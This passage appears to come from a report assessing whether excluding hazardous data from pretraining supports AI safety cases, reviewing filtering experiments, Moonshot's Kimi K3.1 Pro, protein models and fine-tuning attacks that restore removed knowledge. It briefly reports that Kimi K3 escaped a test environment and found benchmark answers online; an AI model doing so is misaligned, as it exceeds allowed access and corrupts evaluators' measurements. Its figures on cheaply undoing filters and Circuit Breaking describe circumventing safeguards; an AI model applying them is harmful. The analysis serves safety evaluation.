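Anthropic ran a similar experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes training pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair was trained on data from which a classifier had removed the documents it scored as most harmful. The paper gives the models' size only as "medium". Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from WMDP was 33.7% without filtering and 30.8% with it, each with a margin of 0.4 points.

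They report this drop of 2.9 points as a 33% reduction. A model that knows nothing would still score 25%, so they subtract 25 from both scores before comparing them:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering removed about one-third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Calculated the same way, the strong filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment removed 42% of the advantage on the multiple-choice test and all of it on the fill-in test.

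Subtracting chance is reasonable, but the percentage doesn't show how little the unfiltered model knew. Suppose a model always answers correctly when it knows the answer, and otherwise guesses with a one-in-four chance of being right. The unfiltered model would need to know about 12 answers in every 100 to score 33.7%, and the filtered model would need to know about 8 to score 30.8%. Under this assumption, filtering removed roughly 4 answers in 100 and left about 8. The scores alone can't show whether those 8 came from real knowledge or from the kind of clue that O'Brien and colleagues found in the biology questions.

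Chen and colleagues found that the filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, exam-level chemistry and biology, prose or code. The results for mathematics were noisier.

Their comparison of filters may be more useful to a reviewer than the headline figure. Before training anything, they tested how well several classifiers separated harmful documents from harmless ones. The most accurate was a large language model given written instructions, which slightly outperformed a small model they had fine-tuned for the task. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they tried using it to recheck the documents the small one flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the classifier tests were misleading because a language model had written the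 test documents, which didn't resemble real pretraining data.

An exclusion test's miss rate is therefore informative only if evaluators measure it on documents like those in the training data. Even then, it helps to examine a model trained on the filtered data.

### Removing words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is an imprecise way to exclude a subject. If a long web page contains one dangerous sentence, a filter must either discard the whole page or keep the sentence. Models can learn from such stray passages. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on English documents, and its developers found that it had learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

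In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. Their models were too small for tests of dangerous capabilities to be informative, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. A classifier labeled each token as medical or not. In one version, loss masking, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, removal, a placeholder also replaced each medical token, so the model never saw it. Only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens. In the documents that a whole-document classifier flagged as medical, about half of the tokens weren't medical.

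The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and token filtering lowered their biology performance only slightly. A second language model rated their written answers to health questions as far less correct than the unfiltered model's. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, one token-filtered model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model's answer linked botulism to food but confused the causes.

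Rathi and Radford's most striking result is that token removal caused a "7,000-fold compute slowdown" in the largest model. They calculate this from the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text:

1. They train a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and plot each one's loss on medical text against the computation used to train it.
2. They measure the filtered model's loss on the same text.
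3. They read off the plot how much computation an unfiltered model would need to do equally well.

For token removal, the answer was about one seven-thousandth of what the filtered model had used. For document filtering it was about one-thirtieth.

These ratios are easier to interpret as model sizes. Larger models in the series train on more text, so computation grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters after token removal, or about 330 million after document filtering. Since 22 million is well below the smallest model in the main series, the 7,000 figure probably involves some extrapolation.

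Loss falls slowly as computation increases, so a moderate difference in loss can correspond to an enormous ratio of computation. If loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.05, for example, 7,000 times less computation would make the loss only about 1.6 times as high. The 7,000-fold ratio therefore doesn't mean that the model has 7,000 times less medical knowledge. The exam results and the botulism answer are better evidence of ignorance than the ratio.

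Two of Rathi and Radford's smaller experiments bear on provenance evidence. In one, they deliberately flipped some of the labels, and even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. In the other, they started filtering only after 40% of training, which made it about ten times less effective by the same compute measure. A clean record of the later part of a training run is therefore weak support for premise 2.

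### Does exclusion work better in larger models?

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as Rathi and Radford's models got larger, as measured by the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In these runs they kept virology papers in the training data but left out texts on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as code in Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the excluded subjects. They trained only one model of each type at the two largest sizes, so the trend is less certain there.

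They suggest, but have not tested, that a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from permitted text. A large model has already learned that and goes on to learn specialist content, which it can get only from specialist documents. If this is right, it is encouraging for premise 2, because the models people worry about are large.

The trend might not continue, though. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, in which case filtering would become less effective above some model size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

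Roland and colleagues also tested a very leaky filter, which left in all unlabelled data when only half of the training data was labelled. The filtered model, which had 800 million parameters, predicted the subjects the filter was meant to exclude as well as an unfiltered model would after 85% of its training. That is a small effect given how much of the data was labelled. A filter that catches 99% of hazardous documents may therefore remove less than 99% of the knowledge, but none of these experiments measures what a model learns from the last 1%.

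### Protein models trained without viruses

Developers have also excluded viral data from the training of two biological models as a precaution. One of them, ESM3-open, is a protein language model. Such models train on sequences of amino acids instead of words and learn to fill in hidden ones. Researchers use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. ESM3-open trained without a large set of viral proteins. The other model, Evo 2, works on DNA and trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

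Measuring how much ability an exclusion removed requires a matched model trained without the exclusion. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained matched models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing all viral proteins took out only about 0.9% of the sequences. They scored each model by the rank correlation between its predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

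Going from the smallest model to the largest raised this correlation on viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071, about a third as much, with filtering. On other proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. As in the language models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the excluded subject grew with size.

The loss varied widely between virus families, however. In the largest model, Maiwald and colleagues could be confident of a loss in predicting mutations only for retroviruses. That loss was 0.342, compared with an average of 0.124, and two other families showed almost none. The unfiltered model was best at retroviruses when filling in hidden amino acids, so it may have had more to lose there. A developer could truthfully report a substantial average loss on viruses even if exclusion had made no difference for the one virus in the threat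 model. Reviewers therefore need results for each subject, just as they need separate miss rates.

A comparison at 650 million parameters gives some support to premise 2. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only certain families of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mainly on those families and didn't make up for the missing data by learning from related viruses. This is more direct evidence than an overall score, but it comes from a single training run per model, and the team stresses that its measures don't track the ability to cause harm.

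Filtered models can still recognise a subject they know little about. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear rule can separate viral proteins from others using the internal activity of ESM3-open, which was trained without viral sequences. Rathi and Radford found much the same for medical words, and they trained a token-filtered model to refuse medical questions. Excluding data therefore need not prevent a developer from also adding refusals.

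### From a lower score to a capability threshold

These experiments are good evidence that excluding documents from training usually causes a model to know much less of what was in them. This supports premise 2 as a statement about averages. An inability argument needs something stronger, because a dangerous task may depend on a handful of facts that the model still knows.

A model can score at the level of guessing and still have some hazardous knowledge. The strongly filtered model in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment scored 24.4% on 1,076 fill-in questions. The 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points, so its true accuracy could be as high as 27%. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it could know about 30 of the answers and still get this result, and whether that matters depends on which answers it knows.

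None of the experiments tests a capability threshold either. To show that exclusion keeps a model below a threshold, such as the apprentice level in the cyber template, researchers would need a matched pair in which the unfiltered model crosses it and the filtered model doesn't. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model answered 53% of the original WMDP-Bio questions correctly, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size from 2024, answered 72%. If the unfiltered model was never dangerous, the filtered model's lesser knowledge can't show that exclusion prevented a dangerous model. To run an experiment that could show this, a developer would have to pay for a second large training run and deliberately build a dangerous model.

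Extrapolating from small models doesn't show whether a larger filtered model will stay below a fixed capability threshold, because "more effective with scale" refers to a widening gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin. The filtered protein models kept improving on viral proteins as they got larger, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. If filtered language models do the same on hazardous subjects, a large enough one could cross the threshold even as the gap widened.

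## Can a strong general model do without the excluded documents?

A filtered model could still manage a dangerous task in two ways. It might infer the missing fact from permitted text. Premise 2 would then be false, because the model would have the dangerous knowledge without having read the dangerous documents. Or it might complete the task through general skill, without the fact. Premise 2 could then be true, but the argument would fail at premise 3, which assumes that a model without the knowledge cannot help with the task.

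The cook who never saw the soufflé page could work out that the oven door should stay shut from knowing that air expands when heated and shrinks when cooled. With enough experience, the cook might instead never think about the rule and just keep adjusting until the soufflé rises.

These two possibilities need different tests. A closed-book question can reveal a fact the model has inferred. But a model could fail every question about the excluded documents and still complete the task by another route, and only a test of the task itself would show that.

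### Inferring a fact from scattered evidence

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on statements giving the distances from one city, identified only by a code number, to well-known cities. The statements never named the city, which was Paris. The fine-tuned models could still identify it as Paris and answer further questions about it, without first working through the distances in writing. The effect was unreliable, particularly for the smaller model and for more complicated patterns.

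A filter that searched for documents naming the mystery city would have found nothing to remove. Deleting every explicit statement of a fact therefore does not remove the fact from the data if the remaining text determines it. But this was a favourable case for inference, because a few distances are enough to locate a point on a map and the models had already learned about Paris. They inferred which known city the code referred to, but learned nothing new about the city. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a model can infer something the remaining text does not determine.

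The models in the filtering experiments showed little inference of that harder kind. Rathi and Radford's models did not recover the missing medical knowledge from the biology left in their training data, and token filtering became more effective as the models grew. Maiwald and colleagues' protein models did not infer a missing virus family from its relatives. However, the largest of the medical models had 1.8 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has about 1,500 times as many, according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. It is also the largest model for which a developer has published scores with and without an exclusion.

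### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with substantially larger post-training compute". Post-training is the developer's fine-tuning after pretraining. Here it was largely reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot ran this on hundreds of kinds of task at once.

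*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up training. Moonshot attributed the improvement to security-related text in its general mid-training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning mix. Mid-training is a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses more carefully chosen material. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack, though rewarding a model for solving security tasks comes fairly close to doing that.

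For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This aim is narrower than making the model unable to carry out cyberattacks, because a model can be very good at attacking software without being the best in the world at it.

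Moonshot measured the effect of removing the data with a test it has not released. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must turn a recently disclosed flaw into a working attack while the program's usual defences are on. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks. A build trained with the data left in solved 90.5% within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the older K3 solved 33.3%.

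The test gives the model the source code and a hint, which supply many of the specific facts about each flaw, so a model that had never read about that flaw would probably be at little disadvantage. The score mostly reflects skill at reasoning about programs, an ability Moonshot chose to keep.

### What the two comparisons show

Moonshot's released model scored 9.5 percentage points lower than the unfiltered build, and this difference is the effect of the removal, assuming the two were otherwise trained alike. Despite the removal, the released model scored 47.7 points higher than K3. The unfiltered build scored 57.2 points higher than K3, so the released model kept about 83% of the improvement.

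The first of these differences may be weaker evidence than it looks. Constantin also reports that Moonshot scored DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, at 85.7%. All four scores match whole numbers out of 21: 7 for K3, 17 for the released model, 18 for DeepSeek's and 19 for the unfiltered build. The test may therefore have only 21 tasks, or some multiple of 21. If it has 21, the released model solved two fewer tasks than the unfiltered build, which could easily be chance. A gap of 9.5 points would need roughly 100 tasks to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The rise from 7 tasks to 17 is much harder to explain by chance.

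Even if the gap is real, it may not slow an attacker down much, because someone who has the weights can run the model as many times as their computing budget allows. If both scores allow three attempts, and if all tasks were equally hard and all attempts independent, the released model would match the unfiltered build's score after four or five attempts. In practice, tasks vary in difficulty and the model may never solve some of them, so a reviewer would also want scores for 10 or 100 attempts.

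Another reason to want more detail is that a model might look up answers during a test. Constantin writes that in August K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot's tasks use flaws that are already public, so a model that escaped in the same way might find descriptions of them. That would inflate its score and could hide some of the effect of the removal.

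### Where did the remaining skill come from?

It would be tempting to call the remaining 81% the work of generalization, but at least two other explanations are available.

K3.1 Pro started from K3's weights, and the exclusion did not cover the training that produced them, so the model still had whatever K3 learned about security in pretraining. More practice on long coding tasks could have made it better at using that knowledge without teaching it anything new about security. Rathi and Radford's late-filtering experiment suggests that training done before the exclusion matters a lot.

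Moonshot may also have missed some security material when it removed documents. Programmers often discuss security in bug reports, code reviews and notes on software updates, and Moonshot found such material mixed into its general data. Maier points out that the announcement gives no information about the training data, so outsiders can't judge how strict the exclusion test was.

The remaining possibility is that the model got better at programming in general and that attacking software is mostly programming. Tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, give this some support. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports the following scores:

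| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (multi-step tasks at a command line) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (cybersecurity) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (cybersecurity) | 41% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode (programming for science) | 59% | 61% |

The extra training helped most on tasks where the model has to act, look at the result and try again, and helped little with hard exam questions. Cyber scores rose along with scores on the first kind of task. This pattern would be expected if the model's cyber ability came mainly from general skill at carrying out long tasks, but it fits the explanation from K3's weights almost as well, because better execution would also help a model use what it already knew.

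Separating these explanations would require training a model of this size with no security material from the start, and nobody has published such an experiment. Outsiders can't repeat Moonshot's comparison because only Moonshot has the unfiltered build.

Independent evaluators can test the released model. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the files were available. Artificial Analysis had run its tests in October on the version Moonshot hosts, so its scores apply to the downloadable weights only if the two are the same model. No independent capability test of the downloaded weights seems to have appeared by early December. An obvious candidate is ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can develop a complete attack from a given flaw. NIST reported that the older K3 scored 32% when UK AISI / CAISI ran the benchmark on it in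 July. Running it on K3.1 Pro would give an outside measure of how much that ability rose.

A reviewer of an inability case would not need to wait until the cause is known. Even if Moonshot had a perfect cryptographic record proving its claim that no security document entered mid-training or reinforcement learning, the model would still solve about four-fifths of a set of realistic attack tasks. This result shows that premise 2, premise 3 or both can fail badly when an exclusion begins partway through training.

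Moonshot's narrower claim about the frontier is better supported, but it depends on the choice of test. The company says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. In Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro also ranks below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which would mean that it adds little for an attacker who can already download V4.1-Flash. On Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, however, K3.1 Pro scores 64% and an October version of V4.1-Flash scores 57%.

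### Why Anthropic judged filtering a poor fit

Moonshot's case concerns software. For chemical and biological weapons, the most direct statement from a large developer came in early 2026 from Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic. Wei explained on X why the company had looked into filtering and decided it was not the right approach for these weapons.

Wei granted that filtering training data has an advantage few other safeguards share. If a model doesn't know about a dangerous subject, its developer need not worry about users tricking it into answering or thieves stealing its weights. But when Anthropic filtered out only very specific information, such as material directly about chemical and biological weapons, the models' abilities in those areas fell relatively little. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but that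 this would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with tools.

The company relies instead on Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow class of dangerous content. Wei did not rule out filtering for other dangers, where the excluded material has few legitimate uses.

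These remarks do not necessarily contradict the 33% reduction that Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025, because the underlying drop was 2.9 percentage points, which a safeguards team could fairly call small. Wei gave no figures, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's later results were any worse.

A participant in the online discussion of Wei's remarks added that Anthropic had already filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the company's threshold for stronger protections. In its public explanation of the release, Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the protections of AI Safety Level 3, its standard for models that might meaningfully help with such weapons. It applied them because its policy requires them unless the company has established that a model is far enough below the threshold. The explanation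 describes classifiers, monitoring, payments to people who find weaknesses, and measures against theft of the weights, but it doesn't mention filtered training data, so it neither confirms nor rules out the participant's claim.

If the participant was right, Anthropic wanted to find that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold and couldn't, even with filtering. This result would be informative for a safety case, because an inability argument needs that finding. But it wouldn't tell us how much the filter achieved. Without scores for an unfiltered Opus 4, we can't tell whether the filter removed most of the hazardous knowledge or hardly any, since the company could have been left unsure in either case.

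### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but thought it left out too much to count strongly for or against filtering. He asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a pipeline with several stages, which Wei did not say and which could give very different results. He also asked whether the tests used textbook-style questions or realistic tasks designed by experts, how the loss of dangerous ability compared with the loss of related harmless knowledge, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

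O'Brien also asked what Anthropic put in place of the documents it removed. In O'Brien's own project, replacing flagged documents with extra copies of general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic did nothing similar, the harm to scientific usefulness that worried Wei might be partly avoidable.

The replacement text repairs a model's knowledge of general biology, which the model would also use to infer the missing facts. The exchange did not explore this drawback. It did not seem to matter for O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small models, but the text might help a much stronger model fill the gaps.

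O'Brien accepted that crude filtering will probably have trouble removing one subject without affecting related ones. To get around Wei's trade-off, O'Brien proposed giving different users different models. A developer could pretrain a model on filtered data and offer it to the general public, who rarely need specialist virology. It could then train a copy further on the removed material and give that copy only to biologists who register. A safety case would need a separate claim for each model, and the exclusion claim would cover only the public one.

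Wei and O'Brien disagree less than it first appears, because they focus on different cases. Wei was discussing a company that keeps its weights private and can put classifiers between the model and the user. O'Brien cares most about open-weight models, whose users can remove every such safeguard. A modest reduction in knowledge may add little protection for Anthropic but still be one of the few protections available to a developer in Moonshot's position.

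Neither of them can settle why narrow filtering had so little effect at Anthropic, and Wei's account is consistent with any of three explanations. The models may have inferred the missing facts, general scientific skill may have been enough to do well on the tests, or the filter may have let too much through. In the last case, the result is weak evidence about generalization.

### Arbitrary facts

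How easily a model can infer a fact depends on how much its other knowledge narrows the possible answers. If N equally likely answers remain, its best guess is right with probability 1/N, however capable it is. Someone who has read about locks still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a stranger's four-digit code in one guess. But a chemist can estimate the boiling point of an unfamiliar liquid from those of similar liquids.

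Many facts lie somewhere in between. The protein models lost more performance on some virus families than on others, which suggests that how much a model can infer without the excluded documents can vary a lot even within one subject. A developer who shows that a model can't infer one part of a subject therefore can't assume the same of the rest.

The people who developed existing weapons had laboratories and test sites, and they observed things that nobody could have deduced from the books of the time. A model that reasons better than they did would still need some of the same observations. Some people object that humans worked out every existing weapon once, so a sufficiently capable model could do it again. They are right to the extent that a fact stays unknown only until someone can run the experiment that reveals it.

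Trial and error can substitute for inference. Someone who can try 5,000 codes on a lock with 10,000 possible codes has an even chance of opening it. This kind of search is fast in software, because an agent can run a program, see what went wrong and try again many times in an afternoon. In biology, a wrong guess may waste weeks of laboratory work, and the model usually depends on a person to do that work competently and report what happened. Threat models often assume that this person is a novice, who may not be able to tell which step failed.

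### Unpublished data and tacit detail

Two kinds of missing knowledge, unpublished data and tacit know-how, mostly give the argument from exclusion no support, though they seem to favour it. A model is unlikely to guess unpublished data, such as measurements that a laboratory never released, but a web-trained model would normally lack them whether or not its developer filtered anything. Experienced people pick up tacit know-how by doing the work and seldom write it down, and filtering documents can't remove the know-how that none of them contain.

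Both may keep a model below a capability threshold. A safety case can claim this, but the evidence would have to come from tests and from people who know the work, because a training record would look the same whether or not the claim was true. Missing tacit detail is also an unreliable long-term safeguard, because models can learn some of it from videos, support forums and other people's accounts of failed attempts. An exclusion test designed around specialist papers would probably let those sources through.

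Excluding documents makes a difference only for facts that appear in a limited number of documents and can't be inferred from the rest of the training data. Even then, withholding a fact protects people only if a harmful task can't be done without it and a few easy trials won't reveal it. Far fewer facts meet these conditions than count as "dangerous knowledge", but they may still include some that matter.

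### What this implies for biology and for cyber

Biology probably has more facts of this sort, because evolution could have settled many details of living things differently, and experiments are slow. Exclusion also has more chances to work when a task has several necessary steps. If a model could correctly fill each of ten independent gaps 80% of the time, it would fill all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). An average score of 80% on questions about those gaps would make the model look more useful than it was.

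However, the calculation favors the filter because it assumes that there is only one route to the goal, that the user can't fill any gap from another source, and that the gaps are independent. In practice, a model that understands the subject well enough to fill one gap will often be able to fill the next. Wei's experience is a reason for caution, because if removing the most specific documents barely lowers a model's ability, either few steps depend on those documents or the model is compensating for their absence.

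Exclusion is harder in cyber. Finding a flaw means understanding what a program does in circumstances its author didn't consider, and good programmers do much the same when they fix bugs. To filter out that skill, a developer would have to remove much of the programming material, and programming is one of the main things people pay to use models for. Cyber also involves arbitrary facts, such as passwords and the layout of a particular company's network, but these are seldom in the training data even before filtering.

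A developer using an exclusion claim in a biological safety case could state which facts the claim depends on. For each threat model, specialists would confidentially list the facts they believe the task requires and mark those that a well-read scientist could derive from permitted text. Testers would then question the filtered model about both groups. If it can supply the derivable facts but not the others, the exclusion is working as the argument requires. If it can supply some of the supposedly underivable facts, either the filter let them through or the specialists misjudged what a model can infer, and premise 2 fails for those facts in both cases.

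Testers should also give the model the whole task, or a safe stand-in for it, because the specialists may be wrong about what the task requires. They will know how people have done it before, but a strong general model might find a way that doesn't need any of the facts on the list.

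## Does the claim still hold after someone fine-tunes the model?

An exclusion claim covers the training updates that produced the released weights, θₙ. Anyone who has those weights can keep training them on any text, and the first new update produces a different model. The developer's proof is still valid for θₙ, but it doesn't cover a model that an attacker has fine-tuned.

Fine-tuning is therefore a defeater for premise 4, which says that the knowledge stays missing from the system people use. This applies to closed models too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers used fine-tuning to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered only through its own service. But a company that runs the fine-tuning itself can inspect the customer's data and withdraw the fine-tuned model. Concordia AI and Z.AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that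 once the weights are public, the developer can't take the release back or see how people use it, and a single modified copy can reach many users.

The attacker in the threat model doesn't have to do the fine-tuning, because copies of a fine-tuned model spread. The cyber template's attacker, a non-expert with $1,000, might not know how to fine-tune a model but could download one that somebody else had fine-tuned. A safety case for an open-weight model should therefore compare the difficulty of fine-tuning with the resources of the most capable person who might publish the result.

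### Relearning cost

Restoring the missing knowledge to a filtered model takes text that contains it, computing power to train on that text, and the skill to do the work. Researchers usually estimate how much is needed by fine-tuning the filtered model until it matches, on some test, an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

A safety case needs relearning to be expensive, but these experiments are better at showing that it is cheap. A successful attack shows that relearning costs at most what the attacker spent, but a failed attack doesn't show that it costs more, because a better method might have worked for the same money.

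The best evidence that the claim can hold after fine-tuning comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 24,453 documents containing proxy knowledge. The runs lasted up to 10,000 steps and covered 305 million tokens. Two runs changed all the weights and two used LoRA. At the end, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one on the proxy questions. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

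One such safeguard is Circuit Breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing. Before any tampering, it lowered the proxy scores about as much as filtering did, and slightly more on multiple-choice questions. From those scores alone, a reviewer couldn't have told which model lacked the knowledge and which was failing to use it.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned both filtered models and models with Circuit Breaking on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' proxy scores didn't change, but Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working. The articles are very unlikely to have taught the Circuit Breaking models the answers, so those models must have had them already. A model that had never learned the answers would have to learn them from new data.

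Filtering isn't always much harder to undo than later safeguards. Rathi and Radford compared it with an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of a subject. In their 1.8-billion-parameter models, undoing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing the unlearning, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering was the easiest kind of filtering to reverse, and it is also the kind a developer can most easily describe in an exclusion claim.

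Even 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that a full run would take about 10 hours on one high-end chip and cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens as roughly enough to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount the models withstood. A reviewer should probably plan on the more pessimistic reading, since nobody has shown what another 10,000 steps would do.

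### Fifty articles or 150,000?

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reports a far lower figure. Its experiment removed the most medical documents from web text, trained models on the rest, and then fine-tuned each model on medical research articles until it predicted such articles as well as an unfiltered model did. The largest filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning. At 2,000 tokens per document, that is about 50 articles, compared with roughly 150,000 for O'Brien and colleagues' 305 million tokens.

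The models differ in size and training, but the gap probably comes mainly from how relearning was tested. Fifty articles can teach a model enough about how medical articles are written to make the next one easier to predict, but they can't contain the answers to hundreds of specific questions. An estimate of how much fine-tuning relearning takes therefore means little unless the developer also says what counts as having relearned.

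Glarou and Jaggi mainly wanted to make relearning harder. After every 50 ordinary updates, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. They compared this suppression with filtering alone and with filtering followed by unlearning. The table shows how many fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match the unfiltered one.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression |
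|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the largest model, suppression increased about 20-fold the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge, and the benefit grew with model size. However, two million tokens of fine-tuning data is only about 1,000 articles. On medical questions, longer fine-tuning left the suppressed models no better protected than token-filtered ones.

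This method is a problem for provenance evidence because it uses the excluded documents during training. A developer who adopted it could no longer truthfully say that they trained the model without any documents that failed the exclusion test. The model would fail the exclusion claim even though it is harder to retrain than one that passes. A training record could show that the developer used the documents only in suppression steps, but the reviewer would still need separate evidence that those steps hadn't taught the model anything useful.

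### Retraining models of DNA and proteins

Several teams have tried to reverse a developer's safety-motivated data exclusion in a biological sequence model. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, a DNA model trained without viruses that infect complex organisms. They held back one species and trained the model on its close relatives. After less than one hour of chip time, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Transfer to more distant relatives was much weaker, and in one of the two virus families they tried, 2,000 fine-tuning steps made no significant difference.

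Wei and colleagues also tested predictions about the effects of mutations. The correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 chip-hours of fine-tuning, close to the level of a protein model trained with viral data. That would cost about $116 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. A simple linear rule fitted to Evo 2's internal activity reached 0.159 even without fine-tuning. Some of the ability that the exclusion was meant to remove therefore seems to have been present before fine-tuning, which is a problem for premise 2 as well as premise 4. Wei and colleagues stress that these correlations are modest and that the model isn't readily usable for harm.

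*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker result from a smaller dataset of 110 viral genomes. The fine-tuned Evo 2 predicted 12 unseen genomes slightly better than it had before fine-tuning, but not significantly better than a control version fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria. When sorting mutations in a virus absent from every version's training data, it scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and a specialist tool scores 0.8. These results support little more than the claim that fine-tuning partly recovered the missing capability.

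Neither team had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so they couldn't measure how much of the lost ability had come back. Maiwald and colleagues could measure this because they had trained matched protein models, filtered and unfiltered. Fine-tuning on the removed viral sequences restored almost all the lost performance at every model size. Fine-tuning their 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive case, took 12 to 20 chip-hours and cost $47 to $79.

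The average amount of computation again doesn't show differences between groups that matter to a safety case. In the 650-million-parameter model, recovering performance on the group labelled pathogens of concern took about a third of the computation needed for unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria.

Maiwald and colleagues also fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the original gap in predicting viral mutations, but only 33% on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same data and stayed ahead. Data on a closely related, permitted task can therefore restore part of the capability that an exclusion removed, although Wikipedia did not help O'Brien and colleagues' language models. An attacker may be able to make some progress without the excluded data.

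### Data and skill

With compute this cheap, the remaining protection has to come from the difficulty of finding the data and knowing how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think data could become the bottleneck. They say the WMDP datasets and test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and they expect truly hazardous material to take more expertise to assemble than these fairly harmless stand-ins. But they say it isn't well understood how the effort put into such a dataset affects the results of fine-tuning on it.

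If the developer removed the documents from a collection of public web pages, they are still on the web, so the exclusion adds to this difficulty only by making an attacker repeat the developer's search. Someone who has gathered the documents could also give them to the model to read instead of fine-tuning it on them. For protein models, Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant data is public.

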